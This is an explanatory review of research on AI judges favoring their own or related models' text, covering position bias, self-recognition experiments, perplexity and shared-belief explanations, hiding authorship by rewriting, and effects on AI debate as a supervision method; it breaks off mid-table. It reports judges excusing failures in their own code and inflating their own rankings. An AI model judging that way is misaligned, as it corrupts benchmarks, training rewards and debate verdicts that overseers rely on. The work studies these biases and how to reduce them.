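# Hiding which model wrote an argument so that an AI judge cannot favor its own

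## AI judges, self-preference and the idea of hiding the author

An AI judge is a language model that reads two or more texts and decides which is better, or which is correct. Developers use AI judges to rank models on benchmarks and to supply the reward signal when training new ones, where human graders would be too slow or too expensive. The texts mostly come from language models as well, so a judge will eventually evaluate its own output or that of a closely related model, and several research groups have found that some judges favor such output. This could inflate a model's benchmark scores. It could also lead a judge to pick the wrong side in a debate between two AI systems, which matters because debate is one of the main proposals for supervising systems with more knowledge than their supervisors.

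One way to keep an AI judge from favoring its own text is to hide the author by rewriting the texts so that nothing in them shows which model wrote each one. Whether this works depends on why judges favor their own text, and researchers disagree about that.

### How a model judges a pair of texts

The usual format is pairwise comparison. In Mahbub and Feng (2026), *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, the judge gets a single prompt containing a long passage, a question about it and two answers under the headings "Answer1" and "Answer2". The judge is told to reply with only "1" or "2". Some researchers also allow a tie. Others use the fact that a language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and compare the probabilities of "1" and "2" to measure how strongly the judge prefers one answer.

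An AI judge's verdict often depends on which text comes first, which researchers call position bias. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) swapped the order of two news summaries and found that GPT-4 reversed its choice 25% of the time, GPT-3.5 58% and Llama 2 89%. Newer models have the same problem. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports inconsistency rates from 25.3% (Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite) to 76.2% (Llama3-8B-Instruct). In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had four families of open-weight models judge one another's answers, and 55.4% of the pairs got a different winner when the order changed.

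Random variation alone cannot explain that last figure. If order made no difference and the judge picked text X with probability *p* on each reading, it would contradict itself with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which never exceeds one half. A rate above 50% therefore means that the judge is partly following position. *BayesJudge* (2026) found a strong lean toward the later text in Claude-Haiku-4.5. Of the 908 pairs on which order affected its verdict, it chose the later text both times in 794 and the earlier text both times in one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, on the same collection of summaries, had only 142 such pairs and a much weaker lean.

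The standard precaution is to show the judge every pair twice, once in each order. Studies handle conflicting verdicts differently. Panickssery and colleagues average the judge's confidence over both orders. Mahbub and Feng discard the pair. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, record a tie, unless one of the two verdicts was itself a tie, in which case the decisive one stands. Each method has a drawback. As Awuni and colleagues point out, turning a conflict into a tie also erases any real preference the judge had on that pair, and discarding conflicts leaves results that describe only the pairs on which the judge was consistent. Showing both orders also does not hide which text the judge wrote.

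### Four terms and one example

Suppose two models read a passage about how a ferry sank and must say what caused it. Model A answers that the captain ignored a storm warning. Model B answers that the crew left a cargo door open. The passage supports model B's answer. Model A then judges the two answers without being told which model wrote each.

If the judge picks the answer about the captain in both orders, it shows *harmful self-preference*, because it chose its own model's answer when the other was objectively better. Chen, Wei and colleagues measure this by taking the questions where the rival's answer is correct and the judge's own is wrong, then counting how often the judge picks its own. This method requires an answer key, so the evidence comes from mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions.

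*Self-preference* is the wider tendency of a judge to favor its own model's text more than the text's quality warrants. Mahbub and Feng, like Chen, Wei and colleagues, use the term for any case in which the judge picks its own answer, then separate the harmful cases from the harmless ones. But a model that writes better answers than its rivals should often pick its own. In Mahbub and Feng's data, DeepSeek-V3's win rate against other models was 73% when it was the judge and 66% according to the answer key, so only the seven-point difference needs explaining. Where no answer key exists, researchers need another measure of quality, such as ratings from humans or from a panel of unrelated models.

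If the judge is instead a smaller model from A's developer, and it also favors A's answers more than they deserve, that is *family preference*. *Preference Leakage* (2025) counts two models as related if they are the same model, if they belong to the same product family, or if one was fine-tuned from the other or trained on its output.

Family preference is hard to measure. A Qwen judge may give Qwen answers high marks because they are good, in which case the other judges will too. Awuni and colleagues therefore held the answers fixed and compared how each family's answers did under a judge from that family and under judges from the other three. No judge evaluated its own output. All four families' answers did better under the judge from their own family, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. *Play Favorites* (2025) had found the effect in GPT and Claude judges but not in Llama or Mistral judges,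 so it may not be universal. Llama's gain was also the smallest of the four in Awuni's study.

*Self-recognition* is a model's ability to identify its own writing. Researchers test it by asking model A which answer it wrote, rather than which answer is correct, and checking whether it does better than chance. The term makes no claim about an inner life, and Panickssery and colleagues say explicitly that they use "self" in an empirical sense. They add that a model can prefer its own text without recognizing it as its own. Much of the later disagreement is about that possibility.

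### Two ways to hide an author

Removing the author's name is the easy part, and most of these experiments never showed one. Names can affect the judge's choice. Panickssery and colleagues labeled each summary with its source and then swapped the labels. On one of two news datasets, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to whichever summary carried their own name. The swap made no clear difference on the other dataset, or for Llama 2 on either one. However, all three models also favored their own summaries when there were no labels, so something in the text was enough to produce the preference.

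A text carries *authorship cues*, features that help to show which model wrote it, such as favorite words, sentence length, frequent lists, or the choice and order of points. Removing these is much harder than removing a name, and researchers have tried it in three ways.

The lightest way to hide the author is to change a few words in one text. Mahbub and Feng replaced two words in the judge's own answer with synonyms. They had a model that was not among the judges choose the words, and told it to leave alone very common words and any that appeared in the question. "The captain ignored the storm warning" might become "The captain disregarded the storm alert". Programs that detect machine-written text use the fact that small edits change a model's perplexity (a measure of how improbable a text is according to the model) more when the model wrote the text itself. If self-recognition relies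 on something similar, changing two words might be enough to disrupt it.

*Judge paraphrasing* goes further and changes the competitor's answer instead of the judge's own. The judge restates that answer in its own words, so that both answers sound like the judge. In the ferry case, A rewords B's answer but keeps its conclusion that the cargo door was to blame.

In *uniform rewriting*, a single model rewrites all the competing texts in one style before the judge sees them. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, used DeepSeek-V3 to rewrite both answers in either an "attractive" or a "humorous" style. They normally measured each judge against a panel of three strong models that included DeepSeek-V3, but they removed it from the panel for this experiment so that it would not evaluate its own writing.

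A synonym swap or a judge paraphrase treats the two texts differently, so whoever runs the comparison has to know which one the judge wrote. Uniform rewriting treats both alike and doesn't require this knowledge, so it is the natural choice for a debate, where the judge may be neither debater but still be related to one of them. It also carries more risk, because both arguments pass in full through a model that might drop or weaken a point. All three methods aim to preserve the substance, so even a thorough rewrite of model A's answer would still include the claim that the captain ignored a warning.

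### When the author can matter in a debate

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate as a way for people to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. In this zero-sum game, two agents each answer a question and then take turns making short statements, after which a human judge decides who gave the most true and useful information. In one example, Alice and Bob debate where to go on vacation, with Alice choosing Alaska and Bob choosing Bali. Alice objects that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge needs no prior knowledge of passports and only has to follow this one line of argument. The method relies on the hypothesis that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Because human time is expensive, Irving, Christiano and Amodei already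 expected trained models to replace the human judge in most debates.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate each other. One copy defended a true statement about a little-known scientific or technological development, and the other defended a false one. Each had three turns of at most 100 words, and both wrote at the same time so that neither had the last word. The experimenters then swapped the order of the arguments and ran the judging again. Debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among the weaker models that served as judges, without any planted beliefs, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance.

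It would be tempting to put Claude Sonnet 4's result down to family preference, since the debaters were Claude models too. But that can't be right, or at least not in any simple form, because *both* debaters were Claude Opus 4.5. A small model of judging from Chen, Wang and colleagues makes the reason plain. Write the score a judge gives a text as the text's quality *Q* plus a bonus *b* that reflects the judge's bias. The probability that the judge prefers text 1 to text 2 is then

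σ((*Q*₁ − *Q*₂) + (*b*₁ − *b*₂)),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns a difference of zero into 50%. Say the two texts are equally good and only the first comes from the judge's own model, with a bonus of 0.4. The judge now prefers it about 60% of the time. If both texts come from that model, both get the 0.4, the difference is zero, and the odds are even again.

A judge's bonus for a particular author's text can tilt a verdict only when the debaters are different models. Much of the experimental work on debate happens to avoid this problem. In Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, the judge comes from the debaters' own family in all five pairings (Gemini 3 Flash, for example, judges Gemini 3.1 Pro), so any bonus applies equally to both sides. The problem could arise if someone ranked rival developers' models by having them debate,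 or used one company's model to challenge another's. Carro and colleagues come close to this in one condition, where Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 argued for opposite statements in a discussion with a human participant, who then gave a verdict. If a Claude model replaced the human, the bonuses for the two debaters would no longer cancel.

When two copies of one model defend opposite answers, a bonus the judge gives for the author cancels out, but a bonus for the answer does not. If the judge already believes that the captain was to blame, whichever copy defends that answer has an advantage. Rewriting the arguments would not obviously remove that advantage either.

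Three explanations of self-preference differ on what the judge is rewarding, and therefore on how much a rewrite that hides the author should reduce the preference. On the recognition view, which Panickssery and colleagues put forward, a judge favors its own text because it recognizes it, so the rewrite should make the preference shrink or vanish. On the familiarity-and-agreement view, a judge favors familiar wording and beliefs it shares, so the rewrite should remove only the part of the preference that comes from wording. This view fits the finding of *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) that judges give higher scores to models more similar to themselves. On the merit-or-error view, the judge's own answer is often better, or the judge repeats the mistake it made as an author, so a rewrite that keeps the content should change very little. Chen, Wei and colleagues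 supply much of the evidence for this view.

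## The view that judges recognize their own text and favor it

Hiding the author is most likely to work if the recognition view is correct. Panickssery and colleagues proposed making this step a standard part of prompting a judge if self-preference turned out to be as common as position bias. The recognition view needs evidence that judges can tell their own text from other text when no name is attached, and that they rate their own more highly *because* they can tell.

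### The experiments with news summaries

Panickssery and colleagues had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and the smallest chat version of Llama 2 each summarize 2,000 news articles, 1,000 from XSUM and 1,000 from CNN/DailyMail. Both collections include summaries written by people. The models wrote one sentence of at most 30 words for each XSUM article and three or four short highlights for each CNN/DailyMail article. The researchers then adjusted punctuation and initial capitals to match the human summaries, which removed some of the most obvious cues to authorship.

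The researchers then showed a model an article with two summaries, one by that model and one by a person or another model. They measured recognition by asking which summary the model had written, and preference by asking which one it preferred. The two prompts were otherwise very similar. The score was the probability that the model gave to its own summary, so 0.5 means no recognition or no preference.

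Without special training, GPT-4 picked out its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy, while GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did only slightly better than chance. All three were best at telling their summaries from human ones, and Llama 2 could not tell its own from those of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. Recognition got worse when a model saw a single summary and had to say whether it had written it. Only GPT-4 could still do this to any real degree, and it was strongly biased against claiming any summary, including its own.

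The researchers had no human ratings of the summaries, so they looked for self-preference by comparing judges with each other. Suppose GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 both judge a pair of summaries, one written by each model. If they agree about quality, their preferences for their own summaries should add up to 1, for example 0.7 and 0.3. The sums exceeded 1, so on at least some articles each model preferred its own summary.

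Panickssery and colleagues then changed how well the models recognized themselves. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 (that is, trained them further) on pairs from 500 articles, rewarding the correct answer to the question of authorship, and tested them on the other 500. Two training examples were enough to raise GPT-3.5's recognition score on XSUM from 0.535 to 0.631. After training on all 500 articles it reached 0.896. The preference score rose almost in step, from 0.582 to 0.618 and then to 0.898, although nobody had trained the model to prefer anything. Some of the scores on both collections were:

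| Judge | XSUM recognition | XSUM preference | CNN recognition | CNN preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, no fine-tuning | 0.672 | 0.705 | 0.747 | 0.912 |
| Llama 2, no fine-tuning | 0.514 | 0.511 | 0.505 | 0.505 |
| GPT-3.5, no fine-tuning | 0.535 | 0.582 | 0.481 | 0.431 |
| GPT-3.5, fine-tuned on authorship (XSUM) | 0.896 | 0.898 | 0.738 | 0.750 |
| GPT-3.5, fine-tuned on authorship (CNN) | 0.764 | 0.787 | 0.959 | 0.970 |
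| GPT-3.5, fine-tuned to pick the longer text (CNN) | 0.574 | 0.572 | 0.169 | 0.188 |
| GPT-3.5, fine-tuned to pick the text with more vowels (CNN) | 0.608 | 0.586 | 0.176 | 0.171 |

Across the fine-tuned models, preference for their own text rose roughly linearly with their ability to recognize it. Training on one news collection also improved recognition on the other, so the models had learned something that applied beyond a single dataset.

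The result for Llama 2 is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. Panickssery and colleagues write that both models exceeded 90% accuracy after fine-tuning. In their table of average scores, the only authorship-trained model above 0.9 is GPT-3.5 trained and tested on CNN/DailyMail, and Llama 2 never exceeds 0.8. The table measures confidence rather than accuracy, so it doesn't directly contradict the 90% claim, but the clear result comes mostly from GPT-3.5.

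### Why fine-tuning helps the case without settling it

A correlation across models that had not been fine-tuned would be weak evidence that recognition causes preference. GPT-4 might both recognize its own summaries better and prefer them more because it is the stronger model and writes better ones. Fine-tuning is more informative because the researchers changed recognition within a single model, and its preference changed too. If general ability explained both, training the model on authorship should have left its preferences unchanged.

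Fine-tuning changes many things inside a model at once, and nobody can check that it changed only recognition. Panickssery and colleagues therefore looked for other explanations. One was that the judge identifies its own text by choosing the better one, so that preference causes recognition. To test this, they had judges compare summaries by the fine-tuned models with summaries by the originals, excluding runs in which fine-tuning had damaged a model's writing. The judges' average preference for the new summaries was 0.46, so training had not made the models better writers. This doesn't fully rule out the explanation, because a judge could still use quality to guess authorship even if the quality of the texts hasn't changed.

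Panickssery and colleagues also checked whether any fine-tuning would have produced the pattern. They trained models to pick the longer summary, the one with more vowels or the more readable one, and trained others to always answer "1" or to answer at random. These models showed the same linear relationship between recognition and preference as those trained on authorship. They take this as support for their view, since preference changed with recognition regardless of what had caused recognition to change.

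These controls can also be read less favorably. After GPT-3.5 had learned to pick the longer CNN/DailyMail summary, its recognition score fell to 0.169 and its preference score to 0.188, though it had been trained on neither question. It may have kept picking the longer summary whatever the prompt asked, since all the prompts end with the same request for a "1" or a "2". A model trained to pick its own summary might likewise keep picking it when asked which one it prefers. This would also produce a straight line, but the line would reflect a habit carried over from training and would not explain why an ordinary judge favors its own text.

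Even before any fine-tuning, GPT-3.5 tended to prefer the XSUM summaries it was more confident it had written, with a rank correlation of 0.41 on a scale from −1 to 1. This is suggestive, but again only a correlation.

Panickssery and colleagues describe their evidence as initial and say that a full proof would need tools for examining the inside of a model that do not yet exist. They also point out that some apparently rival explanations may be part of their own. If a model recognizes its own text by its wordiness, then showing that wordiness affects both the recognition and preference scores does not refute the view. They propose testing the view more directly by paraphrasing a model's text until the model no longer recognizes it, and then measuring whether the model still prefers it.

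### Recognition and leniency in newer judges

Later work supports each half of the view separately. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) examines whether judges are more biased on texts they recognize. The judges checked one text at a time against yes-or-no criteria, many of which had objective answers, such as whether a text contained commas or a program passed a particular test.

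The measure of bias was a ratio. Its numerator is how often a judge wrongly passes criteria that its own texts fail, and its denominator is how often it wrongly passes criteria that unrelated models' texts fail. A ratio of 1 means that the judge treats its own failures the same as those of unrelated models.

Nine open-weight judges (models whose parameters anyone can download) also had to say, for each text, whether they had written it. Pombal and colleagues used the answers to split each judge's own texts into two groups:

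| Task | Ratio when the judge recognized its text | Ratio when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 1.88 | 0.72 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 1.16 | 1.09 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 1.01 | 0.78 |

The programming result roughly matches what the recognition view predicts. Judges were almost twice as likely to excuse a failure in their own code when they recognized it, and they were stricter than usual with it when they didn't. The gap on IFEval is small enough to be chance. On HealthBench, judges showed no special leniency toward the texts they recognized, and the difference comes from their harsher treatment of the ones they didn't.

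This is still only a correlation, and recognition may not be the cause. A judge that thinks a program looks right may be more likely both to claim it as its own and to miss its errors. The split also leaves out GPT-5, the most biased judge in the study, because the researchers ran the recognition test only on the open-weight judges. GPT-5 wrongly passed 38% of the tests that its own code had failed, compared with about 2% for unrelated models.

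Pombal and colleagues also found much more self-preference when judges compared two texts side by side than when they checked one text against criteria. They suggest that seeing a competing text makes it easier for a judge to pick out its own. This fits Panickssery and colleagues' finding that recognition drops when the judge sees only one summary. It is a problem for debate, where the judge always sees both sides.

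The other half of the view is that a judge rates a text more highly because it believes the text is its own. This is easier to test, because a researcher can tell the judge who wrote the text. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), ten judges, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, rated sets of 20 story ideas that models had picked from a fixed list. For each judge, the researchers found 40 pairs of sets, one picked by the judge and one by another model, that the judge had scored about equally without labels. They then presented every set twice, once as the judge's "own selection" and once as the work of "another language model", so one of the two labels was always false.

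Sets labeled as the judge's own scored 0.43 points higher on a seven-point scale than sets labeled as another model's. Whether the label was true made almost no difference. Sets labeled as the judge's own averaged 4.92 or 4.91, depending on which model had actually made them, and sets labeled as another model's averaged 4.50 or 4.48.

The researchers also compared these scores with the ones the judges had given without labels. Gemini 3.1 Pro raised its score by 0.30 for sets labeled as its own and lowered it by 0.34 for the others. Five more judges also raised their scores for sets labeled as their own and lowered them for the others. Claude Opus 4.7 raised its score by 0.28 for sets labeled as its own and barely changed it for the others. GPT-5.5 lowered its score by 0.34 for sets labeled as another model's but did not raise it for those labeled as its own.

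The experiment by Chae and colleagues is a better test of labels than the one by Panickssery and colleagues, who swapped the names of real models. When GPT-4 favors a summary marked as GPT-4's, it may be responding to that model's reputation. Chae and colleagues used labels that named no model, so reputation can't explain the shift. The result still doesn't show that judges recognize their own text, because the prompt stated which text was theirs. When the same judges saw no labels, Chae and colleagues found no clear self-preference after controlling for quality and for how strict each judge was.

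### Models that pick the best answer when asked for their own

The main evidence against the view concerns its first claim, that judges can recognize their own text. *Self-Recognition in Language Models* (Davidson, Surkov and colleagues, 2024) tested ten models, including GPT-4, three versions of Claude 3 and two of Llama 3, using a method based on the security questions banks ask to verify callers. Each model wrote questions meant to help it recognize its own answers later. One asked for an invented entity with three unique attributes. All the models then answered the questions without being told their purpose, and the researchers discarded any answer that named a model or its developer. Finally, each model had to pick out its own answer from a set of two, three or five.

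Davidson and colleagues found no general or consistent self-recognition. Some models beat chance, but others did far worse than chance. With two options, a model that can't recognize its own answer should pick it half the time. When choosing between an answer from GPT-3.5 and one from Claude 3 Opus, GPT-3.5 picked its own only about 30% of the time, while Claude 3 Opus picked its own about 88% of the time. Weaker models kept choosing the answers of stronger ones, and the order of preference resembled a public leaderboard, except for GPT-4. The pattern stayed much the same when the researchers asked the models which answer they preferred instead of which they had written.

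The models seem to have answered "Which of these is yours?" by picking the text they judged best. If this happens generally, recognition and preference will correlate because both questions measure the same thing, and hiding the author will have no effect.

The results by Panickssery and colleagues partly fit the idea that a model just picks the better summary as its own. The strongest model they tested scored highest on recognition, and Llama 2 failed in exactly the cases where its rivals were stronger. But GPT-4 found its summaries no easier to tell from Llama 2's than from GPT-3.5's. If it had just been picking the better summary, it should have found Llama 2's easier to rule out, since Llama 2 was the weaker rival.

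The two tests also differ in ways that could produce different answers. Panickssery and colleagues included human summaries, which every model found easiest to tell from its own, so a model that can only distinguish human from machine text will still do better than chance on average. Davidson and colleagues used only text written by models. They also used open-ended questions instead of short summaries of a shared article, and they recorded only the model's choice, which can hide a slight tendency toward one answer that the probabilities would show. Most importantly, they did no fine-tuning. They found that models don't reliably recognize themselves when asked, but the cues could still be in the text, and GPT-3.5's scores after fine-tuning suggest that they are.

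On a few of Davidson and colleagues' own questions, certain models also identified their own answers more than 90% of the time, usually because an answer had a telltale opening, a refusal or unusual formatting. But no question gave more than five of the ten models an accuracy above 70%, and models did no better on questions they had written themselves.

Family preference is another difficulty for the view, since a judge that recognizes its *own* text has no obvious reason to favor a relative's. In the programming tests by Pombal and colleagues, GPT-oss-120B was about six times as likely to excuse its own failures as those of unrelated models, and about nine times as likely to excuse GPT-5's. This may be partly because a stronger model's errors are harder to spot. The judge may also mistake a relative's text for its own, which would not be surprising, since Davidson and colleagues found that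 answers from the same family were generally close to one another in a statistical comparison. The recognition view can explain family preference only if "recognition" includes such mistakes about who wrote the text.

### Showing judges the names

If judges don't reliably recognize their own text, telling them who wrote it should increase self-preference. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested this on medical answers with eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. Each model answered questions from practicing doctors, then ranked all eight answers to each question from best to worst. The researchers compared the rank each judge gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven judges gave it. If a judge ranks its own answer fourth and the others rank it fifth on average, the bias is one position.

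With names hidden, all eight judges ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by an average of 1.22 positions over 620 questions. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the difference was almost three positions. Doctors had not finished reviewing the answers, so some of these judges may have been right to disagree with the rest.

The researchers then had the same judges rank the same answers to 200 of the questions again, this time with each answer labeled with the name of the model that wrote it. The bias fell from 1.24 to 1.15 positions, a drop of about 8%. Showing the names slightly reduced self-preference, so hiding them would, if anything, make it slightly worse. When the researchers looked at each judge separately, only the reduction for Claude Opus 5 was clear after they corrected for making several comparisons.

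Ansari and colleagues conclude that the judges have an affinity for their own output and are not recognizing its author, since nobody told them who wrote it. This doesn't follow, because on the recognition view judges work out the author from the text, and the study didn't test whether they could. The instructions told the judges not to guess which model had written an answer, but we can't know whether they complied. If they had already recognized their own answers from the wording, showing them the names would have told them nothing new, and we should expect it to have only a small effect.

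This result is harder to reconcile with that of Chae and colleagues, whose labels clearly raised scores. One possible reason is that the label "your own selection" directly identifies the work as the judge's own, while a model name does so only if the judge knows that the name refers to itself. The judges in the medical study also ranked eight answers that differed in quality, whereas Chae and colleagues deliberately chose sets that the judge considered about equal. A label may matter most when the judge has little else on which to base its decision. Together, the studies provide a good deal of evidence about how 2026 models respond to labels, but very little about whether they still recognize their own writing without them, because neither study measured recognition from the text.

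### What the view predicts about rewriting

The blind rankings in the medical study confirm that hiding names is not enough, so the text itself has to change. For GPT-3.5, the recognition and preference scores are almost the same in most rows of the summary experiment. If the view is right, a rewrite that lowers recognition to 0.5 should also lower preference to about 0.5. GPT-4 might keep some of its preference. On CNN/DailyMail, it preferred its own summaries (0.912) more than it recognized them (0.747), so the preference may partly have another cause, such as its summaries being better.

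To test whether a judge favors its own text because it recognizes it, researchers must rewrite the text to hide its source, then ask the judge which text it wrote and which it prefers. If the judge still recognizes and favors its own text, the rewrite has failed and the view remains untested. If the judge no longer recognizes its text but favors it just as much, recognition was not the cause. The judge favors its own text in both cases, so a study that measures only preference can't distinguish them.

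A thorough rewrite could easily remove the openings, refusals and odd formatting that revealed which model wrote an answer in Davidson and colleagues' test. Other cues will be harder to remove. The fine-tuned GPT-3.5 reached its score of 0.896 on single sentences of at most 30 words, with punctuation already adjusted, so even short, plain text can be enough to identify its author. Just two training examples noticeably improved recognition, so a judge trained further on rewritten arguments might learn whatever cues the rewrite left behind.

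The view also suggests that both texts should be disguised in the same way. In the label experiment, GPT-5.5 penalized other models' work and gave its own no bonus. If only its own text were disguised, a judge like this could still penalize the rival's. Model names also have to be removed, even when the wording is uniform. Chae and colleagues repeated their experiment with 90 research proposals that Claude Haiku 4.5, which was not one of the judges, had rewritten in one style. The "own" label still raised the overall score by about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale.

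## The view that judges favor familiar text and shared beliefs, whoever wrote it

A rival explanation to the recognition view is that judges favor text that is easy for them to predict or that agrees with their beliefs, whoever wrote it. A model can easily predict its own text because it consists of words the model would have chosen, and the text also tends to defend what the model already believes. If judges reward either property, they will favor their own output, along with anyone else's output that has the same property. This would also explain why a judge would favor a related model's text, which is hard to explain on the recognition view.

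### Perplexity as a measure of familiarity

Researchers usually measure familiarity by perplexity. A language model reads a text one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. For a text of *N* tokens, *w*₁ to *w*ₙ, written in reply to a prompt *q*, the perplexity is

exp(−(1/*N*) Σ log *p*(*w*ᵢ | *q*, *w*₁, …, *w*ᵢ₋₁)).

Perplexity equals one divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to the text's tokens. The lowest possible value is 1, for a text that the model predicted with certainty.

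In the ferry case, suppose model A has read the passage, the question and the words "The captain". It gives "ignored" a probability of 1/4, then "storm" 1/8, then "warnings" 1/2. The product is 1/64 and the geometric mean is 1/4, so the perplexity of these three words is 4, the same as if each had been one of four equally likely words. Another author might make the same claim with the words "disregarded gale alerts", and A might give those words probabilities of 1/16, 1/32 and 1/8. Their perplexity is 16, so this wording is much less familiar to A.

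But perplexity depends on a text's conclusion as well as its wording. If A tends to conclude that the captain was to blame, it also assigns "captain" a higher probability than "crew" as the start of an answer. A text that shares A's conclusion is therefore slightly easier for A to predict, even in an unfamiliar style. Only a few words of a long answer state its conclusion, so wording probably accounts for most of its perplexity.

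### Do judges reward text that is easy to predict?

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, used Chatbot Arena, a collection of 33,000 conversations that each contain a user's question, answers from two models and a human verdict on which was better. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and six open models from the collection served as judges. The researchers measured self-preference by comparing how often a judge agreed with people when they preferred its own answer and when they preferred the rival's. GPT-4 agreed 94.5% of the time in the first case and 42.5% in the second. This difference of 52 percentage points was the largest among the eight judges, and three of the open models slightly underrated their own answers.

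The researchers then calculated the difference in perplexity between the two answers in each pair, sorted the pairs into bins by that difference, and compared the judge's choices in each bin with people's. People's choices serve as a baseline because the more predictable answer may also be the better one. Four judges (Vicuna-13B, Vicuna-7B, Koala-13B and OASST-Pythia-12B) favored the more predictable answer more strongly than people did.

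The most important comparison was between pairs with and without the judge's own answer. At the same difference in perplexity, four of the six open judges, all but Dolly and StableLM, chose an answer about equally often whether or not they had written it. All the judges found their own answers more predictable on average than other models' answers. Wataoka and colleagues conclude that judges favor familiar text in general, and favor their own because it is familiar.

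The main gap in this evidence is GPT-4, which had the largest bias but whose perplexities the researchers could not obtain. They added several Llama 2 and Llama 3 models to cover stronger judges, and these also favored low-perplexity text more than people did. However, Chatbot Arena had no human verdicts on those models' own answers, so the researchers could not test whether the models favored their own text beyond the effect of perplexity. The evidence is also correlational, because nobody changed a text's perplexity to see whether the verdict changed.

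One example of GPT-4's bias suggests that familiarity may involve more than wording. A user asked for a list of blue items. GPT-4 explained that it could not see physical objects before giving a list, while GPT-3.5 gave only a list. The human judge and GPT-3.5 preferred the plain list, but GPT-4 preferred its own answer. Wataoka and colleagues suggest that advanced models may reward answers that follow their own policies on how to respond. A rewrite in a new style could easily keep the disclaimer, so GPT-4 could still prefer the answer.

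Pombal and colleagues tested the perplexity explanation on newer judges and found less support for it. For each of their nine open-weight judges, they sorted the outputs of all twelve models into quarters by how predictable they were to the judge. Within each quarter, they recalculated their ratio of the judge's leniency toward its own failures. If perplexity fully explained the leniency, the ratio would be about 1 in every quarter.

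In the most predictable quarter of outputs, where perplexity was roughly matched, judges wrongly passed failures in their own code 1.48 times as often as failures in unrelated models' code. The 95% interval is wide, from 1.10 to 2.61. The ratio was 1.03 for medical conversations, a tiny but statistically clear excess, and 0.94 for following instructions, which is consistent with no self-preference. The other quarters provide little evidence because they contain so few of the judges' own outputs. In the third quarter, for example, the programming ratio was 17.63, with an interval from 0 to 44.

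Matching by quarters is also coarse. Most of a judge's own outputs fall in the most predictable quarter, and they may be the most predictable texts within it, so familiarity could still explain part of the 1.48. I would not treat the test as a refutation of Wataoka and colleagues, partly because their judges compared two answers instead of checking one against a criterion. But the test makes it unlikely that perplexity explains all of the leniency toward code. A judge that wrote a faulty program presumably did so in the belief that it would work, and that same belief, rather than the wording, may make it lenient when it grades the program.

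### Agreement with the judge's own answer

A judge that blames the captain has a reason to favor any answer that also blames the captain, however it is worded. This is *shared belief*. It differs from familiarity, and either can occur without the other. For example, model B could blame the captain in a style unfamiliar to A, or blame the cargo door in a style just like A's.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* provides evidence on shared belief from 9 judges and 39 models. Each model answered 8,707 hard questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro twice, once by choosing from a list of options and once in free text. The judges saw the free-text answers and had to say whether each was correct, without an answer key. The researchers measured how similar a model was to a judge from the multiple-choice answers alone, so writing style could not affect the measure. The similarity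 is

κ = (*c*ₒ − *c*ₑ) / (1 − *c*ₑ),

where *c*ₒ is the probability that the two models choose the same option, and *c*ₑ is the probability for two independent models with the same accuracies. Suppose two models are each right on 60% of four-option questions. If they were independent, they would both be right 36% of the time and would choose the same wrong option about 5% of the time, so *c*ₑ is 0.41. If they actually agree on 60% of the questions, κ is about 0.32. A positive value means that they tend to succeed on the same questions or make the same mistakes.

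The correlation between a model's similarity to the judge and the score the judge gave it averaged 0.84. Some of this reflects accuracy, because weak models usually resemble a strong judge less. With accuracy held constant, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model had scored 51% on the multiple-choice version and Qwen2.5-7B only 41%.

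Shared belief is a natural explanation, because a judge without an answer key has to rely on its own knowledge and tends to accept mistakes it would have made itself. But models that make the same mistakes may also write alike, and the judges read free text in its original style, so they may be favoring familiar style instead. To separate the two causes, an experiment would need to use a familiar style to defend an answer that the judge rejects.

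*Blinded by Generated Contexts* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2024), a study of how models use conflicting sources, has a similar difficulty. It gave a model a question and two passages of similar length that led to different answers, one from Wikipedia and one written by a language model. On questions where only the Wikipedia passage led to the correct answer, GPT-4 was right 17.7% of the time when the other passage was its own, although it had answered all of these questions correctly from the Wikipedia passage alone.

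GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 2 each wrote passages and each read the passages of all four. The result is a 4×4 table of how strongly each reader relied on each author, on a scale from −1 (always following Wikipedia) to 1 (always following the model-written passage). Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalyzed this table and found an own-model premium of 0.148. The averages behind it convert easily into the share of answers that followed the model-written passage, leaving out the few that matched neither one:

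| Author of the model-written passage | Average score | Share of answers following it |
|---|---|---|
| The reader itself | 0.595 | 80% |
| Another model from the reader's family | 0.555 | 78% |
| A model from the other family | 0.393 | 70% |
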